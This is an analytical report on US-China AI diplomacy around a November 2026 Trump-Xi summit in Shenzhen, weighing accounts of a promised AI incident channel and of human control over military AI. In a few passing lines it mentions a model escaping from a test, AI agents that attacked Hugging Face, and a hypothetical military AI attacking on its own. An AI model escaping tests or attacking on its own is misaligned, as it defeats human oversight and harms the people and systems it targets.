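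China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, had written in a very different tone on 13 September, accusing "hostile forces" of spreading political rumours with AI-generated content and saying that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. He promised better tools for assessing AI risks and more international cooperation, especially with developing countries, but did not mention talks with the United States. Beijing also remained suspicious of American motives. On 1 October the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted that Beijing saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back (*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026). Bresnick added that Chinese leaders were optimistic about managing near-term risks, which would make outside help seem less urgent.

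Trump's language had softened too, but he still did not want to fall behind China. In that position, he could accept an alert system quite easily but would have more trouble with anything that slowed American companies.

### The last days before the summit

On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia. He had perhaps been Washington's strongest advocate of selling American AI hardware to China, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026). Members of Congress who favour a tougher line on China used the scandal around his departure to push three bills that would further restrict technology exports. A quarrel over new restrictions could have spoiled the Shenzhen summit.

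*Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi was promoting AI cooperation on 18 November, while the Nvidia affair and the chip restrictions overshadowed Trump's visit. Bessent was due to take part in an AI dialogue on the sidelines, so the promised November exchange looked likely to happen. Observers still thought a big change unlikely. Ryan Hass of Brookings thought the Chinese wanted to "prolong this fragile stability" for as long as they could. If he was right, Beijing had a reason to keep the AI talks going and to avoid arguments over difficult details, such as which accidents it would have to report.

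## What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the afternoon of 19 November, for the third time that year. They discussed AI, and afterwards each side described some common ground. But the incident channel that both governments had promised in September does not appear in the Chinese readout or in Trump's and Bessent's reported television remarks.

Ng reported that the meeting lasted about an hour. The leaders, speaking through interpreters, also had to cover Taiwan, tariffs, farm exports, illegal drugs and Iran. That left only a few minutes for AI, too little time to work out an alert threshold, so officials would have had to prepare any details beforehand. Either the officials had nothing ready, or the two governments chose not to publish what they had.

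### What Beijing published

In the official English readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout does not record Trump's answer to this proposal, or any agreement on AI.

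According to the readout, the two sides agreed only to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua's longer Chinese text adds that the plan is meant to carry out the two leaders' existing agreements. Those agreements could include the September promises on AI, but neither version gives the plan's contents or date.

Xi no longer mentioned the AI dialogue, the benefits of AI or its misuse, all of which appear in Xinhua's Chinese account of the September meeting in Washington. He spoke of coordination, which suggests joint action and so goes further than exchanging views, but he named no body to carry it out.

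The change from "misuse" to "safety risks" could matter for the channel. A model that escapes from a test is a safety problem even if nobody has misused it, so the November wording covers accidents better. However, the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Xinhua translated it as "safety", while EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) uses "security" for the same remark. Xi's phrase is better evidence that Beijing was willing to discuss a broad range of dangers than that it had accepted a duty to report its own accidents.

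The Chinese text also reports that Trump called for more cooperation in agriculture, energy and "super intelligence". In September, before Trump's executive order on the name, the same news agency reported him as saying "artificial intelligence". Beijing now seems willing to use Washington's term when it reports an American's words, while keeping "AI" for Xi's. The shorter English version leaves out Trump's call for cooperation.

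Both leaders were more willing to claim results on other subjects than on AI. Xi said that cooperation on drugs, the return of illegal migrants, and telephone and online fraud had worked well, and Trump credited joint work on fentanyl. On AI, the readout covers only what the two countries should do. Xi said that the key to stable relations was to act on what the leaders had agreed, and that communication between the two governments' teams had to continue. He was speaking about the whole relationship, but the remark would apply well to the channel that both sides had promised eight weeks earlier.

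### Trump's "minimum guardrails"

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both strongly interested in it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," and adding that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum.

The headline goes further than the quotation, which expresses a view that guardrails would be good but no agreement to set them up. The leaders had not discussed what a guardrail is, so they had little to instruct their officials to build. Trump told Fox News after the Beijing summit in May that "we want to have some guardrails", and six months and two summits later he was still only expressing a wish for them.

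The exact words are also uncertain, because BigGo's quotations look like translations back into English. Ng quotes Trump telling Xi that the Board of Trade had brought "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship". In BigGo's version, the body is a "Trade Council", the relationship is "very unbalanced", and China's "insatiable appetite" for American crops becomes "limitless demand". The meaning is similar in each case, so BigGo is probably right about what Trump meant on AI, but little can be inferred from the specific word "minimum".

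Trump gave another interview from Shenzhen, to Fox News, and the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) lists super intelligence among its subjects. Fox broadcast it live on the evening of 18 November in the United States, which was the morning of 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump didn't meet Xi until that afternoon, so the interview can't be evidence of what they agreed.

### Bessent's account of a military agreement

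Bessent made the most specific claim. On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

If Bessent is right, this goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, since it would also cover conventional forces. But his description changed as he spoke. He began with "any military decisions", then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover even a drone choosing which way to turn, while the last would cover only the start of a large operation and would let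 a machine choose targets once a person had given the order to begin.

"Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who approves a list of targets without time to check it is involved in the decision, but the American experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue would not call that meaningful control. Defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles already have to react faster than people can, and Bessent did not explain whether the agreement would exempt them. It is also unclear how the agreement would apply to a cyberattack, where an AI agent might make thousands of small decisions after one human command.

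The Chinese readout does not include this agreement. Xi's statement about human control is compatible with it, but he was speaking about AI in general and did not mention armed forces. In 2024, China's own summary repeated the sentence on nuclear weapons, which made that understanding much easier to rely on. Beijing may consider a promise about conventional forces too sensitive to publish, or Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as a firmer commitment than Xi intended.

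There is some reason to suspect the second. In May, Bessent also spoke more definitely than any other American official about what the leaders had agreed on AI, and his timetable for the talks proved wrong. In September the White House announced that Xi had agreed to the name "super intelligence", but Chinese documents kept using "AI". On the other hand, Bessent had told his New York audience on 10 November that he expected the two sides to discuss keeping human judgment in command. So officials had probably prepared the subject, and it would be odd if the leaders had not mentioned it.

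Trump's remark to NBC is harder to reconcile with Bessent's. If Trump had just agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human, he could have given that as a good example of a guardrail, yet he said they had not defined the term. Perhaps he thought of the military point as separate.

Nine days later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Verification would be very hard in any case. Inspectors can count missiles, but a weapon that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight.

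| Claim about the meeting | Who made it | Support from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| The countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control | Xi, in the Chinese readout | Partial: Trump favoured guardrails in general terms |
| At least "minimum guardrails" would be good | Trump, on NBC | Not in the Chinese readout, though Xi's remarks are compatible |
| Humans must be involved in major military decisions | Bessent, on CNBC | Not in the Chinese readout, which has only human control of AI in general |
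| The countries should cooperate more on super intelligence | Trump, as the Chinese readout reports him | Xi called for coordination on safety |

#### What the military rule would mean for an incident channel

A rule that a human must launch every major operation would give the incident channel a clear use. If an AI system attacked a Chinese network, Beijing could ask Washington whether a human had ordered the attack. A "no" would mean the attack was an accident, and the two sides could start working out how to stop the system.

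But the same rule would make that answer harder to give honestly, because a government whose military AI had attacked by itself would have to admit both that it had lost control of a weapon and that it had broken its own leader's promise. The problem is smaller for civilian systems like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the rule Bessent described would not apply to them.

### The incident channel

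In September, the South Korean news agency Yonhap treated the channel as the main news, putting it ahead of Iran and shipping tolls in the headline and summary of *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the November meeting did not mention the channel. EconoTimes noted that the account described no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders, and BigGo drew the same conclusion from Trump's remarks.

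The summit accounts therefore describe the channel as Bessent had on 10 November, as something the two governments intended to set up. They do not specify which office on either side would run it, what type of incident would call for a message, or when it would open. The promised memorandum between the two armed forces is missing from the Chinese readout too.

Both sides may still have supported the idea. Beijing may have left it out of its readout because it had already published the promise, and officials could have exchanged contact details for their duty offices without announcing it. But the summit was the obvious occasion to announce progress, and both leaders had an interest in showing some.

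The Board of Trade gives a rough idea of how long the AI channel might take to set up. The leaders agreed on the board in Beijing in mid-May, and it first met, by video, six months later, on 13 November, even though both governments talked about it constantly. At that pace, the AI channel would open in late March 2027. An eight-week wait is therefore weak evidence of failure, though a telephone line between two offices should be quicker to arrange than a list of tariff cuts.

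### Whether the November dialogue took place

It remains unclear whether Bessent took part in the AI dialogue that Stan had expected on the sidelines of the summit.

Bessent and He Lifeng, the two lead negotiators, could have held a session of the dialogue in Shenzhen that day. Bessent travelled there with Trump, and the Chinese readout lists He among the officials at the leaders' meeting. Neither the readout nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a session, but both are about the leaders. A short silence about talks between officials is weak evidence that none took place, because China's Commerce Ministry announced only on 19 November that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting six days earlier.

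Trump and Xi exchanged views on AI themselves, and either government could cite that exchange if accused of missing the deadline. But a few minutes between two presidents would be a poor substitute for a separate dialogue, which was meant to give specialists time to compare how they test models.

The table compares the package that the South China Morning Post's sources described in October with the Chinese readout and Trump's and Bessent's reported remarks.

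| Reported element | Position before the summit | What the summit accounts contain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Both governments had promised a channel, with no opening date | No channel, threshold, contact office or opening date |
| Information exchange | Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models | A call by Xi for more "communication and coordination", without naming what to share |
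| Regular dialogue | Both governments had promised one more exchange in, or by, November | A conversation about AI between the leaders; no schedule for officials, and no word on whether the dialogue met |

Bessent claimed the most progress on human involvement in military decisions, which was not one of the three. An agreement in principle between leaders needs no staff or procedures, so it is easier to produce at a summit than a working alert system.

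### Chips, APEC and Putin

Three days before the meeting, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips. The new rules targeted Chinese companies that use advanced American chips in data centres outside China. These companies can rent computing power there without importing any hardware, which Washington regarded as a loophole in the existing export controls. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that "remote access has been curtailed". He added that the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them.

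Beijing had protested about such restrictions in Geneva, but this time it received Trump warmly, and Xi still called for coordination on AI safety. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. Beijing seems to have decided that stable relations mattered more that week than a public quarrel about chips. Bessent said the Jensen Huang scandal did not come up either.

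So the two governments can discuss AI safety shortly after a new round of chip controls, but Beijing gives up very little by talking. A harder test would be whether a Chinese official sends Washington an embarrassing warning in the same week that Washington tightens those controls again.

Bessent's remarks would not have encouraged an incident channel. In the interview in which he announced the military agreement, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An incident channel could help with such attacks, for example by letting Washington ask Beijing to find out who was running the model, but Bessent is not quoted as proposing that. He may simply have been speaking to an American audience that wanted to hear about winning.

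#### The wider APEC meeting

The 21 APEC members also discussed AI. On 17 November, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired their senior officials' meetings, said the members had reached an "important consensus" on AI. He listed safe deployment and responsible use among the subjects, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

The leaders' published work mostly dealt with subjects other than AI incident response. Summing up on 19 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi described a statement on how new technologies can promote jobs and prosperity. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his briefing, it covers employment, public services and digital infrastructure. Wang presented it as an example of putting people first and using AI for good, but did not say it included any arrangement for reporting accidents. Washington probably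 found a text about jobs easier to accept than one about rules.

Trump told the other leaders at the same gathering that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, EconoTimes reported. That ruled out the sort of universal standard that Wang Yi had asked for in October. Trump also said that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

#### The declaration with Russia

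Trump and Xi also held a three-way meeting with President Vladimir Putin of Russia, which did produce a joint declaration. Its four points, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), cover reforming the United Nations, producing more refined oil, limiting the reach of the International Criminal Court and avoiding nuclear war, but not AI.

In the fourth point, the three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It was a natural place for Washington and Beijing to add a sentence asking Moscow to endorse their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Perhaps nobody proposed this, or perhaps Russia refused. The new dialogue could still take up the subject.

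### How observers judged the summit

The White House fact sheet *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), issued on 20 November, presented the trip as a great success. Trump held a press conference the same day. Ordoñez (2026) wrote in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* that Trump offered few results apart from a joint statement.

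Chinese state media were more pleased. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Shen and Wang, 2026) quotes observers who thought Trump's friendly tone could help relations keep improving and make room for more contact. The article appeared in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, and much of the praise it reports is for Shenzhen's clean streets and new buildings. Still, better relations would help the channel, because Beijing has tended to stop answering American calls when it is angry.

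Analysts elsewhere doubted that the good mood would last, citing the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Trump's party had just lost heavily in the midterm elections.

George Chen of The Asia Group, who was in Shenzhen for the meeting of business leaders, gave Ng a more practical explanation of why some subjects moved faster. He said farm trade is fairly simple to advance, whereas AI and chip controls are contentious, so both sides may prefer to start with something easy and build trust. Chen had argued in September that substantive progress on AI would come only after trust. On his view, an incident channel might have to wait until farm trade has helped build that trust.

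Chen's point may be too pessimistic about the channel, but it explains the order of business in Shenzhen. Trump wanted something for farmers after the elections, and a hotline would have helped him little in the agricultural states.

### Miami in December

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In September they promised to support each other's summits, APEC in China and the G20 in the United States.

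The Miami agenda, as Reuters described it, is mainly about trade. The two countries have not completed their planned tariff cuts, and their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. BigGo reported that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen to continue the truce, but Reuters wrote the next day that its future appeared to depend on Miami. Reuters's account is the safer one, because Bessent described a "robust discussion" of trade but gave no specifics.

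In December Bessent and He Lifeng will have less than a month to save the truce, and busy negotiators tend to put off work that has no deadline, such as the incident channel. The action plan that the leaders ordered in Shenzhen could still set an opening date for the channel, if the plan covers AI at all. Bessent said he was approaching the Miami meeting with "a very realistic point of view".
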